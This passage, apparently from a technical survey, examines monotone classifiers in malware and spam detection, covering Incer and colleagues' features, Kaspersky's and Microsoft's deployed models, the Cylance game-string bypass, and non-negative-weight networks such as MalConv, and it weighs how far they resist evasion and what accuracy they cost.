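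Incer and colleagues encoded the number of files that a program opens or writes as a series of yes/no features, each with a power of two as its threshold. A program that opens 40 files has the features for at least 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 files. Opening more files can turn on the next feature but cannot turn any off. With features for ranges, going from three files to five would turn off the feature for two to four files. But the paper's list of the most important features has names such as FileWrittenCountFeature_2_4, which look like ranges. The names may be left over from an earlier version. If they do describe ranges, these features are not monotone, because writing a few more files could turn them off.

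Digital signatures needed the reversed coding. A signature from Microsoft is good evidence that a program is harmless, and a malware author can remove one but would have great difficulty getting one. The repaired feature is therefore 1 when a program is *not* signed by a particular trusted company. Only trusted signers count, because a new signature would be easy to create. Each trusted signer had to have at least 100 benign programs and no malicious ones in the training data, and Incer and colleagues checked the resulting list by hand.

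They also kept changes to the registry, operations on other processes, and the security company Symantec's reputation rating, which depends on how often a program has run on other people's computers. They dropped network addresses, which an attacker can change by using another server, and the names of mutexes, which are markers that some malware uses to avoid infecting a computer twice. They also dropped header data, as well as sequences of system calls, because an inserted call breaks up a sequence. This left eight of the 13 categories and about 100,000 of the 200,000 features.

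Some of these judgments are debatable. Incer and colleagues kept file names because, they argued, malware usually needs the files it uses. That is convincing for the documents that ransomware has to read and overwrite, but less so for files that malware creates itself, since renaming those should be about as easy as renaming a mutex. By one measure, the second most useful feature in the classifier was whether a program opened a file called SAItest.txt.

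Many features also come from dynamic analysis. Malware that recognizes the test environment and does nothing would lose its file, registry and process features at once. Packing can hide imports from static analysis, so a change that raises the packer feature may lower others. The guarantee covers neither case. Incer and colleagues present their detector as a way to make evasion harder and acknowledge that real attacks are more complex than adding known features.

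### Sixty-two percent detection instead of seventy-five

The data came from VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus products. They covered 5.7 million scans of 1.1 million programs from 2011 to 2014. A program counted as malicious if at least four products flagged it.

A detector has to classify programs that appear after it is trained. Incer and colleagues therefore chose five dates between March 2013 and June 2014. For each date, they trained classifiers on 500,000 earlier scans, using only the labels available by then, and tested them on the next 40,000. They compared a monotone classifier that used the reduced set of features with an ordinary one that used all of them. Both had 1,000 trees and a target false positive rate of 1%.

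On average, the monotone classifier detected 61.9% of the malware at a false positive rate of 1.0%, compared with 74.6% at 0.9% for the ordinary classifier. Incer and colleagues call this difference of about 13 percentage points the cost of security. Even without any attack, the share of malware that got through rose by half, from 25% to 38%. The difference ranged from 8 points in July 2013 to 20 points in June 2014.

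In an earlier test that split the files at random instead of by date, the monotone classifier detected only about 50% of the malware at the same false positive rate. This is surprising, because a random split lets a classifier learn from files newer than those it is tested on, which usually improves the results. The smaller training set of 160,000 programs may partly explain the low detection rate.

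Neither classifier stayed accurate over time, so both would need regular retraining. In the June 2014 test, the monotone classifier trained in March 2013 detected 44% of the malware with a false positive rate of 4.6%, while the ordinary one detected 47% with a false positive rate of 3.8%.

The 13-point loss reflects both the monotonicity constraint and the removal of half the features. The comparison did not include an ordinary classifier trained on the reduced features, so it cannot separate the two effects. The dropped features could account for much of the loss, since network addresses and sequences of system calls can be informative as long as nobody manipulates them.

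Later comparisons on identical features show that the monotonicity constraint alone can substantially reduce detection performance. In tests on Android apps by Herzog and colleagues, it lowered the F1 of boosted trees from 0.38 to 0.24. The loss is often much smaller in other fields. *What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (2025), a benchmark on credit scoring, found that the loss was small on average but varied between datasets and depended on whether the constraints matched the true relationships in the data.

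That condition probably explains much of the contrast. A lender who requires the predicted risk to rise with a borrower's debts is requiring something that is usually true anyway. The designer of a malware detector requires that no import ever lower the score, even though some imports are more common in benign programs. This stops attackers from lowering the score by adding those imports, but it reduces accuracy because the detector can no longer treat their presence as evidence that a program is benign.

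### When a benign file contains everything a malicious one does

Part of this loss of accuracy is unavoidable with any monotone model, however much training data it has. Let x be the features of a malicious file and z those of a benign file that has all the same features and perhaps some more. Then xᵢ ≤ zᵢ for every i, so a monotone score f must satisfy f(x) ≤ f(z). Any threshold low enough to catch the malicious file also flags the benign one, so the detector must either miss the malicious file or flag the benign one.

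Suppose we have 300 malicious and 1,000 benign programs. Two hundred of the malicious programs have a feature that no benign program has, so they are easy to catch. The other 100 have only two features, which are that they connect to the internet and set a startup key. Thirty of the benign programs are backup tools that do both and also come with an uninstaller. The other benign programs do neither.

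An ordinary classifier can give the uninstaller a negative weight, catch all 300 malicious programs and raise no false alarms. A monotone classifier must score the backup tools at least as high as the 100 simpler malicious programs. It can either catch all the malware with a false positive rate of 3%, or leave the backup tools unflagged and catch only 67% of the malware. A vendor that tolerates a false positive rate of at most 1% has to accept the 67% detection rate. The ordinary classifier loses its advantage once malware authors include an uninstaller.

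How much detection is lost depends on how many benign files contain the malicious features. If there were eight backup tools instead of 30, the vendor could flag them all with a false positive rate of 0.8% and still detect all the malware. A few large benign programs therefore reduce detection only slightly, even if they contain the features of many malicious files.

Only this kind of containment forces a monotone classifier to make mistakes on a given collection of files. If no benign file contains all the features of a malicious one, the defender can flag every file that has all the features of at least one known malicious file. That rule is monotone, since adding features to a file cannot undo a match, and it makes no errors on the collection. But it would detect new malware poorly because it only memorizes old examples, so a practical classifier can lose more accuracy in training than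 containment alone forces.

The reversed signature features let a monotone classifier score a benign program lower than malware even when the program has all of the malware's other features. If a trusted company has signed a backup tool, for example, the feature "not signed by this company" is 0 for the tool and 1 for the malware. A monotone classifier can therefore still use benign evidence, provided that attackers cannot fake it.

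More features help for the same reason, because each one may be something that a malicious file has and the benign file lacks. Herzog and colleagues appear to have found that when the detector used 10,000 features, 32% of Android malware had no features beyond those of some single benign app. The figure fell to 14% with 100,000 features and to 3% when the detector could use every feature in an app.

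Gimenez and colleagues' results on Windows programs fit this pattern. With EMBER, a standard set of several thousand features, the constraint lowered the AUC of boosted trees from 0.975 to 0.927. With 40 features hand-picked as hard to manipulate, it lowered the AUC from 0.923 to 0.762. The two sets differ in more than size, so this is only suggestive. But if the constraint does reduce performance more when there are fewer features, the effects of the two causes behind Incer and colleagues' 13-point loss cannot simply be added, because dropping half of the features removed information and probably also increased the loss from monotonicity.

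### Flagging a file if either classifier does

Incer and colleagues also tried to recover the lost detection by running both classifiers and flagging a file if either did. The combination is not monotone, since the ordinary classifier can still be fooled, but any file that the monotone classifier flags stays flagged no matter how much content the attacker adds.

Together, the two classifiers produce the false positives of both, so each needs a stricter threshold than it would alone. In one version, tested on the November 2013 data, the monotone classifier detected 56% of all malware at a false positive rate of 0.56%, and the ordinary one detected 69% at 0.79%. Combined, they detected 73% at 1.1%. Added content cannot help the 56% evade detection, but detecting the other 17% depends on the ordinary classifier alone.

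An attack on that 17% may still fail, because whatever the attacker adds to fool the ordinary classifier can only raise the monotone score, possibly above the threshold. The 56% is therefore a lower bound on the hybrid's detection rate under an additive attack, as long as the assumptions about the features hold.

The monotone classifier alone detected 61.6% of the same malware, also at a false positive rate of 1.1%. The hybrid's guaranteed detection rate is about 6 points lower than that, but it detects 11 points more when nobody attacks. It detects more than the monotone classifier unless attackers evade detection with about two thirds of the malware that only its ordinary part catches. The ordinary classifier detected 73.7% at a slightly lower false positive rate, but the hybrid detects more once attackers get 2% of the detected malware past the ordinary model.

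On all five dates, the hybrids had a false positive rate close to 1%:

| Test data after | Monotone alone | Ordinary alone | Hybrid | Monotone part of the hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 March 2013 | 57.1% | 68.1% | 77.9% | 55.3% |
| 28 July 2013 | 76.8% | 85.0% | 85.1% | 74.3% |
| 18 November 2013 | 61.6% | 73.7% | 72.4% | 53.1% |
| 3 February 2014 | 56.7% | 69.3% | 66.3% | 47.8% |
| 3 June 2014 | 57.2% | 76.9% | 74.0% | 49.5% |
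| Average | 61.9% | 74.6% | 75.2% | 56.0% |

The hybrid's average is slightly higher than the ordinary classifier's, but only because of the unusually good result in March 2013. On the last three dates, its detection rate was one to three points lower. That loss is small given that more than half of all malware can no longer evade detection through additive attacks, and a vendor could use the hybrid without giving up its existing detector.

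## Monotone models in behaviour monitoring and commercial antivirus

At least two antivirus companies have put monotone models into their products. Microsoft took the idea from Incer and colleagues and applied it to files. Kaspersky researchers came to it from a different problem, judging a program while it is still running.

Malware that stays inactive in a test environment must still act maliciously on a victim's computer eventually, so some antivirus products monitor programs there and stop any whose score reaches a threshold. The monitor logs each event on its own line, recording the event's type, such as creating a file, and its arguments, such as the file's name.

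Chistyakov, Lobacheva and colleagues (2018), in *Monotonic Models for Real-Time Dynamic Malware Detection*, explain that existing classifiers for behaviour logs were designed for complete logs. While a log is still growing, their verdict can switch back and forth between malicious and benign. Adding partial logs to the training data doesn't help, because nobody knows how to label them. A malicious program may behave innocently for a long time before doing harm. Malware could also lower its score with harmless activity, such as starting several processes from a standard directory.

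With a monotone model, a new line in the log cannot lower the score. A program that reaches the threshold therefore stays flagged whatever it does afterwards, and a program whose complete log scores below the threshold was never flagged earlier.

### From log to score

For the score to be monotone, every step between the log and the score should be monotone. Chistyakov and colleagues started from an ordinary 2017 model and changed its non-monotone steps.

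The model first turns the log into a graph that links each event type to every argument it has occurred with. New lines add links and never remove any, so this step did not need to change. The next step looks for patterns in the graph. In the monotone version, a pattern is any set of event types together with all the arguments they share. Suppose a program has created the files a.txt and b.txt and deleted a.txt. One pattern is creation with both files, and another is creation and deletion with a.txt. If the program now also deletes b.txt, the second pattern gains b.txt, and no pattern disappears or shrinks.

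The model describes each pattern with 136,087 numbers, which count its event types and the pieces of its arguments, such as the parts of a file path. An embedding layer compresses these to 300 numbers by multiplying them by a matrix of learned weights. Chistyakov and colleagues replaced each weight with its absolute value, so the 300 numbers can only rise as a pattern grows.

A log contains many patterns, and the model has to merge them into one description. The 2017 model took the minimum, maximum and average of each number across all patterns. A new pattern with low values would lower the minimum and the average, so the monotone version keeps only the maximum (max-pooling). It then adds 382 counts of common groups of events, which also never fall when the log grows.

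The resulting 682 numbers go to a classifier. Chistyakov and colleagues tried a weighted sum with non-negative weights and a deep network with four hidden layers, which again used absolute values. They also tried a min-max network, which computes ten groups of 20 weighted sums with non-negative weights, takes the lowest sum in each group, and outputs the highest of these ten. A fourth type, the lattice network, was unstable in training and performed much worse.

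Training compares every benign log b in a small batch with every malicious log m. If their scores are s(b) and s(m), the penalty for the pair is

max(0, s(b) − s(m) + 1)²

The penalty is at least 1 whenever the benign log scores as high as the malicious one, so the average penalty is at least 1 − AUC. Lowering that average therefore pushes the AUC up.

### Complete logs and running programs

Kaspersky's sandbox, a controlled environment for running suspicious programs, supplied 2.9 million logs for training and 1.2 million for testing. Chistyakov and colleagues measured the AUC using the score of the complete log. They also measured it using the highest score that the program reached after any line, because a monitor would have stopped the program there if that score was above the threshold.

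| Model | AUC on complete logs | AUC while the program runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.999998 | 0.511 |
| Monotone, weighted sum | 0.987 | 0.987 |
| Monotone, deep network | 0.992 | 0.992 |
| Monotone, min-max network | 0.994 | 0.994 |

On complete logs, monotonicity lowered the AUC only slightly but greatly increased the number of ranking errors. The ordinary model ranked a benign log above a malicious one in about 2 of every million pairs, and the best monotone model did so in about 6,200. Chistyakov and colleagues give no detection rates at a fixed false positive rate. At worst, an AUC of 0.994 could mean that 0.6% of the benign logs rank above all the malicious ones. A vendor that tolerates one false alarm in 100,000 benign programs would then detect nothing.

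The ordinary model did hardly better than guessing while programs were still running. Chistyakov and colleagues attribute this to the many benign features it had learned to use. Benign evidence can lower a program's final score, but it comes too late to prevent an alarm. Suppose an installer sets itself to start with Windows, which raises its score to 4, and then does many ordinary things that lower it to −5. A malicious program ends at 3 and never scores higher. The model ranks the two correctly on complete logs, but the installer looks worse if they are ranked by their highest scores. The lack of partial logs in training probably also contributed, because the model had not learned how to score a program that had barely started.

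The figure of 0.511 comes from a random subset of 1,000 test logs, because rescoring a log after every line takes the ordinary model a long time. The subset is large enough to establish the collapse. Even if only 100 of those logs were malicious, the standard error would be about 0.03, and the gap is almost 0.5.

The comparison puts the ordinary model at a disadvantage, however. A benign program counts as a false alarm if it scores high even once, and nobody had adapted the model to partial logs. A vendor might instead wait for several high scores in a row before stopping a program. The experiment shows that a model built for complete logs cannot be used unchanged for live monitoring, but monotonicity may not be the only remedy.

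The monotone models' results are the same in both columns because their highest score is always the last one, so these results don't measure how early a model raises the alarm. In one example, a ransomware program's score crossed the threshold after about 350 events. By then the program had encrypted some files, but stopping it would have saved the rest. In two other examples, the score jumped when a program saved the address of a cryptocurrency mining server and when another passed a long encoded script to PowerShell, a legitimate Windows tool. Analysts can easily see why such actions are suspicious.

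A score that never falls might also cause false alarms on long-running programs. Repeating an event with the same arguments adds nothing to the graph, but the 382 counts keep growing. A browser that stays open for weeks could accumulate more events than any sandbox log contains.

Kaspersky slides from 2018 list deep-learning behaviour monitoring as part of the company's business product but do not describe the model. The 2021 edition of Kaspersky's *Machine Learning for Malware Detection* describes nearly the same steps from log to score and states that all the network's weights are positive and all its activation functions monotone. According to the company, malware cannot escape detection by adding harmless activity, and analysts can more easily find the events behind a false alarm. The first benefit follows from the design, but Kaspersky gives no detection or false positive rates for the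 network in use.

### Microsoft Defender

Microsoft's first monotone models were much simpler. They were logistic regressions, which convert a weighted sum of features into a probability, with no negative weights allowed. In July 2019 Microsoft announced that its antivirus product, Defender, had been using them since late 2018. By the time of the announcement, Defender had three monotone classifiers for different kinds of attack.

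These models run on Microsoft's servers. The antivirus software on a computer sends a description of a file's features and receives a verdict. *Protecting the Protector*, by three Microsoft researchers (Parikh, Stewart and Treit, 2018), had pointed out that a model on the user's own device would let attackers try out variants of their malware unobserved. With the models on its servers, Microsoft can watch attackers' tests.

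Microsoft says one of the three classifiers protects an average of 200,000 devices a month from malware that nothing else would have blocked. This is the only figure it gives for the classifiers' benefit, and it counts devices, so a few widespread malicious files could account for much of it. The company doesn't report how many harmless files the classifier blocks. It says the monotone models detect less malware overall than ordinary ones, which agrees with Incer and colleagues' tests.

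Microsoft's main example of misleading benign evidence is the digital signature. Some attackers pose as registered businesses to obtain the certificates that software companies use to sign their programs. Parikh and colleagues also described a 2017 attack that used fake traffic to try to build up a certificate's reputation. LockerGoga, ransomware that appeared in early 2019 and hit industrial companies, carried a signature that Windows would accept as valid. An ordinary classifier may treat such a signature as evidence that a program is benign, but Microsoft's monotone models ignore signatures. With Incer and colleagues' features, the signature would have counted in LockerGoga's favour only if the signer was on their list of trusted companies.

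Microsoft writes that monotone models can catch such attacks when other defences fail. It doesn't say how many copies of LockerGoga the monotone models caught, or whether the ordinary models missed any.

The monotone classifiers are a small part of the system. In Microsoft's *Unmasking Malicious Scripts With Machine Learning* (2020), Geoff McDonald, who wrote the 2019 announcement, said that the system has about 90 models and that all of them process each of its roughly 800 million daily queries. Further classifiers combine the models' outputs, which can be either yes/no verdicts or probabilities. This method is called stacking.

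Stacking a monotone model with an ordinary one can undo the monotone model's guarantee. Suppose the final score is 3m + 4r − 3, where m is the monotone model's probability and r is the ordinary model's, and the system flags a file at zero or above. A malicious file with m = 0.8 and r = 0.9 scores 3.0. If the attacker adds benign content that lowers r to 0.05, m stays at 0.8, but the final score drops to −0.4 and the file is not flagged. Incer and colleagues' hybrid avoids this because it flags a file whenever either classifier does. Microsoft has not published its rule for combining classifiers, though the 200,000 devices suggest that a monotone model's result is sometimes enough to flag a file.

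To test how well stacking works when some models are unreliable, Parikh and colleagues added ten classifiers that gave random answers. The detection rate fell only from 96.2% to 95.8%, and the false positive rate rose from 0.87% to 0.91%. But an additive attack is a much more serious problem than random answers, because it may push many ordinary models towards "benign" at the same time.

### Strings from a computer game

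Microsoft's announcement also referred to an attack reported that month. Two researchers had got malicious files past CylancePROTECT, an antivirus product that relied heavily on a neural network, by appending text strings from a popular computer game. The product scored files from −1,000 (most malicious) to +1,000 (most benign). Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) reports that the strings raised the score of Mimikatz, a well-known hacking tool, from −852 to +999. They also worked on all ten of the most common malware programs of May 2019 and on 88.5% of a sample of 384 malicious files.

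This was the old good word attack, but against a commercial product and with unmodified strings from a single game. The game was on a short list of programs that the product treated as exceptions. The researchers guessed that Cylance had first added the game to the list to stop false alarms and later retrained the network to classify it as harmless. That retraining would have led the network to treat the game's strings as evidence that a file was harmless.

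A monotone network could not have learned that lesson, but its vendor would still have had to stop the false alarms on the game. An exception for the exact file would be safe, because a file with anything added no longer matches. If the exception also covered similar files, attackers could try to make their malware similar enough to qualify.

Cylance disputed the extent of the problem. The attack worked on 50% of files in the company's own tests. In SC Media's *Researchers bypass Cylance's AI-based AV solution by masking malware*, Cylance said that the attack got past only one of the product's components, and only in certain circumstances. CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), a public warning, concluded that evasion would take little effort at either success rate, since even unskilled attackers could append strings to a file.

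Within three days, Cylance announced a fix that would detect manipulated features, enable the model to detect when some features had too much influence, and remove the features that were easiest to manipulate. None of these changes makes the model monotone. Adi Ashkenazy, one of the two researchers, argued in SearchSecurity's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass* that a real fix would require different features, much less reliance on strings, and a retrained model.

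Cylance declared the flaw fully fixed, but the CERT Coordination Center expected that attackers could still exploit the remaining features. In September, Skylight Cyber reported that the same strings still worked on the home edition. It could not check the business edition.

Microsoft called its monotone models key to preventing this type of attack. Mathematically, added strings cannot lower a monotone model's score as long as they can only raise feature values. But Microsoft reported no test on the altered files, and its final verdict also depends on how it combines the models.

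### Other vendors' experiments

CrowdStrike, another security company, tried a softer constraint. In *Hardening Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attack* (2019), David Elkind copied each training file, appended random text to the copy, and added a training penalty that pushed the network to represent both versions in the same way. On public EMBER data, the network became harder to evade with random text, and with a small penalty it also classified files better. But added content can still lower a file's malware score, and an attacker can choose text that works better than random text. Elkind stressed that the results have no bearing on CrowdStrike's own products. CrowdStrike's *Leveraging the Dark Side* (2023) describes how the company retrains its models on automatically generated evasive files.

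Kaspersky's 2021 article *How to confuse antimalware neural networks* describes an attack on a network similar to the one in the company's own product. The network inspected files without running them. It was trained on about 300 million files and detected roughly 60% of malware at a false positive rate of 0.001%. A white-box attack that only added strings and sections removed 89% of the detections, and adding strings alone removed 80%. Attackers who knew the features but not the network did about as well by training a substitute network. Distillation and training with random additions did not stop the attack.

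The article recommends monotone networks to make the attack infeasible, but Kaspersky did not test one and does not say that its static detector uses one. Positive weights alone would not have been enough to rule out the attack with those features, because some of them describe the randomness of a file's bytes, which added content can lower as well as raise.

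## Neural networks with non-negative weights

Kaspersky recommended monotone networks for static detection without testing one, but others had already tried them in two 2018 papers. Alex Kouzemtchenko of Google applied them to Android apps, and Fleshman and colleagues to Windows executables and spam. In both papers, the networks were monotone because none of their weights could be negative.

### From one weighted sum to many layers

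Fleshman and colleagues start with logistic regression. When none of its weights are negative, the constant b has to be, so it flags a file when

w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d ≥ |b|

A file with none of the features is benign, and it stays benign until it has enough malicious evidence to reach |b|.

A neural network arranges many such sums in layers. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant of its own (its bias), and applies an activation function. The usual choice is ReLU, which turns negative values into zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). A network with two hidden layers computes

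h = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

k = ReLU(W₂h + b₂)

s = w·k + b

If all the weights in W₁, W₂ and w are zero or more, raising a feature cannot lower any value in h, and therefore cannot lower any value in k or the score s. The biases can have any sign because they are the same for every file.

The non-negative constraint has to cover every layer, because added content could otherwise lower the inputs to the last layer, even if those inputs are never negative. Fleshman and colleagues write that non-negative weights and inputs in the last layer are enough, but they constrained all the layers in their own experiments. Herzog and colleagues tested a DREBIN network with only the output layer constrained, and a white-box attack that transplants benign code evaded it every time.

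The network also needs a single output. Many classifiers have one output for "malicious" and another for "benign" and compare the two. Added content can then raise the benign output above the malicious one even if no weight is negative.

Training needs only one extra step. Ordinary gradient descent moves each weight in the direction that lowers the loss L, and the constrained version then sets any negative weight to zero:

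w ← max(0, w − η ∂L/∂w)

where η is the step size. A weight that would have gone from 0.02 to −0.03 becomes 0, and it can rise again later if that lowers the loss. Chistyakov and colleagues used absolute values instead, and other networks use exponentials. An exponential is never exactly zero, so a benign feature would keep a tiny positive weight, whereas clipping can remove the feature completely.

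### Which rules the network can represent

Suppose a detector should flag an app that has features A and B, or feature C. With each feature coded as 1 or 0, a non-negative network can compute

s = ReLU(A + B − 1) + C − 0.5

The ReLU unit outputs 1 if the app has both A and B, and 0 otherwise. The score is therefore at least 0.5 for every app the rule covers and −0.5 for all others.

The same construction works for any monotone rule over yes/no features, because every such rule can be written as a list of feature combinations that each trigger an alarm. The network needs one ReLU unit per combination. For a combination of k features, the unit adds them up and subtracts k − 1.

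This only works if biases can be negative. If they also had to be zero or more, no ReLU unit would receive a negative value, so each unit would pass on its sum unchanged and the network would reduce to a single weighted sum. A weighted sum can express "A and B, or C", with weights of 1, 1 and 2 and a threshold of 2, but it cannot express "A and B, or C and D". The pairs AB and CD would each have to reach the threshold while AC and BD each stayed below it. This is impossible because the combined weight of AB and CD equals the combined weight of AC and BD.

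The list of combinations can be extremely long. In *Size and depth of monotone neural networks*, Mikulincer and Reichman (2022) study networks of threshold units, which output 1 if their input reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. They prove that for some monotone functions, a network without negative weights needs a number of units that grows exponentially with the number of inputs, while an ordinary network needs far fewer. A constrained network of practical size may therefore be unable to represent some monotone rules.

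A network with non-negative weights cannot represent a rule such as "A and B, but not C", however large it is. Kouzemtchenko (2018), in *Defending Malware Classification Networks Against Adversarial Perturbations with Non-Negative Weight Restrictions*, compares attacking a malware classifier to finding a rule of this form and then adding C. In the earlier example, such a rule, with the uninstaller as C, would have separated the backup tools from the malware.

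### Counts and other numerical features

Non-negative ReLU networks are more limited when features can take more than two values, because they can only compute convex functions. ReLU is convex, meaning that its graph never bends downwards. Adding convex functions with non-negative weights gives another convex function, and so does applying ReLU to one. The network's score halfway between two files therefore cannot exceed the average of their scores.

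Convexity rules out some simple monotone rules. Suppose a detector should flag programs that make at least 10 network connections and at least 10 registry changes. A program with 20 connections and no registry changes should score below zero, and so should one with 20 registry changes and no connections. A program with 10 of each is halfway between them, so a convex score must be below zero there too, and the network misses it.

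A defender can avoid the problem by replacing each count with yes/no features such as "at least 10 connections", much as Incer and colleagues did with powers of two. The rule then becomes "A and B", which the network can represent.

Another solution is a different kind of network. Sill (1997), in *Monotonic Networks*, introduced the min-max network, which divides its weighted sums into groups:

s(x) = min over groups k of ( max over sums j in group k of (w_kj · x − t_kj) )

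All the weights w_kj are positive, and the thresholds t_kj can take any value. The maximum lets the score bend upwards and the minimum lets it bend downwards. If zero weights are allowed, two groups with one sum each are enough to express the rule above: min(connections − 10, registry changes − 10). Kaspersky's behaviour model reversed the order of the maximum and minimum, which Sill notes is also possible.

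Sill proved that min-max networks can approximate any continuous monotone function with bounded slopes as closely as desired. The proof places a grid over the possible inputs and gives each grid point p its own group. The group outputs the target function's value at p for every input that does not exceed p in any feature. When an input does exceed p in some feature, the group's output rises so steeply that another group soon has a lower value. The minimum over all groups therefore lies between the target's values at the grid points just below and just above the input. With a fine enough grid, these two values are almost the same.

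With 10 grid points per feature and 10 features, this construction would need 10 billion groups. Networks used in practice are much smaller. Sill used five groups of five sums to predict corporate bond ratings from 10 financial ratios. The average test error was 3.43, compared with 3.77 for the best ordinary network, so the constraint improved predictions where the true relationship was roughly monotone.

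*Monotone and partially monotone neural networks* (Daniëls and Velikova, 2010) extended some of Sill's results to problems in which only some of the inputs have a monotone effect. Partial monotonicity would suit a detector with some features attackers cannot change at all, since benign evidence from those features could safely lower the score.

Min-max networks can be hard to train because only one weighted sum determines each file's score and the others receive no gradient. *Smooth Min-Max Monotonic Networks* (2024) reports that training often gets stuck in poor solutions. The paper replaces the minimum and maximum with smooth versions. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) also builds on the min-max design, passing each maximum through a small monotone network before taking the minimum.

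Another approach keeps the usual layers and changes the activation functions. Mikulincer and Reichman show that four layers of threshold units are enough to approximate any continuous monotone function, but gradient descent cannot train these units directly because their output is flat on both sides of the threshold. In *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025) alternate ReLU with its mirror image, min(0, z), which bends downwards. They prove that four layers are also enough with these activations.

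### A constrained network for Android apps

Kouzemtchenko rebuilt Grosse and colleagues' main network, with all the DREBIN features, and repeated their attack with added manifest entries.

| Network | Evasion rate | Malware missed | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.7% | 6.29% | 0.21% |
| All weights zero or more | 0% | 6.29% | 0.75% |
| Best penalty on negative weights | 18.86% | 11.15% | 1.71% |

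The constraint more than tripled the false positive rate, so Kouzemtchenko's conclusion that it prevents the attack without a significant loss of accuracy is too favourable. At DREBIN's ratio of benign to malicious apps, the share of alarms that are correct falls from about 95% to 85%. In an app store, where malware is rarer, it would fall further.

The penalties were meant to regain some accuracy by discouraging negative weights instead of forbidding them. One penalty grew with the size of each negative weight and the other with its square. The squared penalty gave no meaningful protection, probably because it hardly discourages small negative weights. The first penalty did worse than the strict constraint on every measure.

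Kouzemtchenko suspected that later layers were multiplying small negative weights by large positive ones, which a penalty on individual weights would not catch. But penalizing the units' outputs, or the separate products in each sum, did not help much either.

The paper also casts doubt on distillation, which Grosse and colleagues had found promising. A distilled network appeared to cut evasion to 3.4%, but 95.3% of the altered apps that Kouzemtchenko had made using the ordinary network also fooled the distilled one. Distillation only hid the gradients that the attack uses to choose its additions. A monotone network's protection does not depend on how the attacker chooses additions.

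Herzog and colleagues later found a much larger loss of performance with the same type of network. They trained it on apps from 2021, updated it every month with 400 newly labelled apps, and tested it on apps from July 2022 to December 2024. No attack evaded the constrained version, but its F1 was only 0.13, compared with 0.38 for the ordinary network. Their network used only 10,000 features, which probably made the loss larger, but using 100,000 raised the constrained network's F1 by only about 0.04. The rest of the difference may come from testing on newer apps, since Kouzemtchenko does not mention separating the training and test apps by date.

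### How MalConv reads a file

Fleshman and colleagues' main target was MalConv, the network that reads raw bytes. Raff, Barker and colleagues (2017), in *Malware Detection by Eating a Whole EXE*, designed it to need no knowledge of the file format, since malware often breaks the format's rules. In the version that Fleshman and colleagues used, it processes a file as follows:

1. **Padding.** The network takes 2.1 million symbols. If the file is shorter, a special padding symbol fills the remaining space.
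2. **Embedding.** A table converts each symbol into eight learned numbers. The byte values themselves would be misleading, because byte 65 is not necessarily closer in meaning to byte 66 than to byte 200.
3. **Convolution.** The network divides the input into windows of 500 symbols. Each of 128 filters computes a weighted sum for every window and so looks for one kind of pattern.
4. **Gating.** A second set of filters produces a number between 0 and 1 for each result, and the network multiplies the two. This lets it suppress a pattern in some contexts.
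5. **Max-pooling.** For each filter, the network keeps only the highest value from all the windows.
6. **Verdict.** Fully connected layers turn the 128 remaining numbers into a probability that the file is malicious.

Max-pooling suits executables because their contents can appear in almost any order. Raff and colleagues also found that max-pooling worked better than averaging, which can obscure a malicious pattern that occurs only once in a large file.

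Appended content adds new windows, and as long as the old windows stay the same, the new ones cannot lower a filter's maximum. In the ordinary MalConv, some filters respond to benign-looking patterns, and negative weights in the last layers let these patterns lower the score. If the weights in those layers are non-negative, a higher maximum can never lower the score. The network still cannot be monotone in the byte values, because bytes have no natural order from benign to malicious.

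Fleshman and colleagues expected the defence to work for content inserted between functions as well, but an insertion shifts everything after it. Unless the insertion's length is a multiple of 500 bytes, the code after it is divided into different windows, which may lower the filters' maximums.

### Appended bytes, n-grams and good words

Fleshman and colleagues trained both versions of MalConv on 2 million files and tested their accuracy on 80,000. They then attacked 1,000 malicious files with Kreuk and colleagues' method, which chooses the appended bytes by following the gradient. The attack got 95.4% of the files past the ordinary network but only 0.6% past the constrained one. For the 4.6% that the ordinary network still caught, its output was rounded to exactly 1, which left no gradient to follow. A persistent attacker could get around that by removing the network's last step, the one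 that turns a score into a probability.

They also tested logistic regression on the million most common six-byte sequences (n-grams), each used as a yes/no feature. Training gave about 67,000 of them nonzero weights. Adding the 41 most benign sequences, at most 246 bytes in total, let every malicious file evade detection, but none did when the weights were non-negative.

The third test used spam, with the 10,000 most common words as features. Adding seven words got every spam message in a 2006 collection past the ordinary filter, and adding four did the same for a 2007 collection, but added words could not fool the constrained filters.

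| Classifier | Accuracy | Precision | Detection rate | Evasion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv | 94.1% | 91.3% | 97.2% | 95.4% |
| MalConv, non-negative | 89.4% | 90.8% | 88.8% | 0.6% |
| N-grams | 95.5% | 92.6% | 98.7% | 100% |
| N-grams, non-negative | 91.1% | 91.5% | 88.5% | 0% |
| Spam 2006 | 96.5% | 97.4% | 99.3% | 100% |
| Spam 2006, non-negative | 82.6% | 91.2% | 82.0% | 0% |
| Spam 2007 | 99.7% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 100% |
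| Spam 2007, non-negative | 93.6% | 96.2% | 94.0% | 0% |

The malware detectors' accuracy fell by only four or five points, but the share of malware they missed rose from 2.8% to 11.2% for MalConv and from 1.3% to 11.5% for the n-gram model. Precision hardly changed. Fleshman and colleagues argue that vendors prefer this kind of loss, since they would rather miss some malware than block harmless programs.

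However, the figures suggest that all four malware detectors flagged roughly 8 or 9% of benign files, far more than a vendor could accept. The figures therefore don't show how much the constraint reduces detection at a realistic false positive rate. Fleshman and colleagues acknowledge that their models are less accurate than commercial products and attribute this to their more limited data.

Accuracy fell most on the 2006 spam collection, where the error rate rose from 3.5% to 17.4%. If the test messages contained the same share of spam as the whole collection, the constrained filter blocked about 15% of legitimate mail. This may be because legitimate messages share many words with spam and the ordinary filter relied on other words, such as names and work topics, to recognize legitimate mail.

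To limit the loss, Fleshman and colleagues suggest using the ordinary model by default and switching to the constrained one during an attack. A drop in the constrained model's confidence could trigger the switch. But an attack that doesn't trigger it would be checked only by the ordinary model. Incer and colleagues' hybrid avoids this risk by always running both classifiers.

### Padding as evidence of malware

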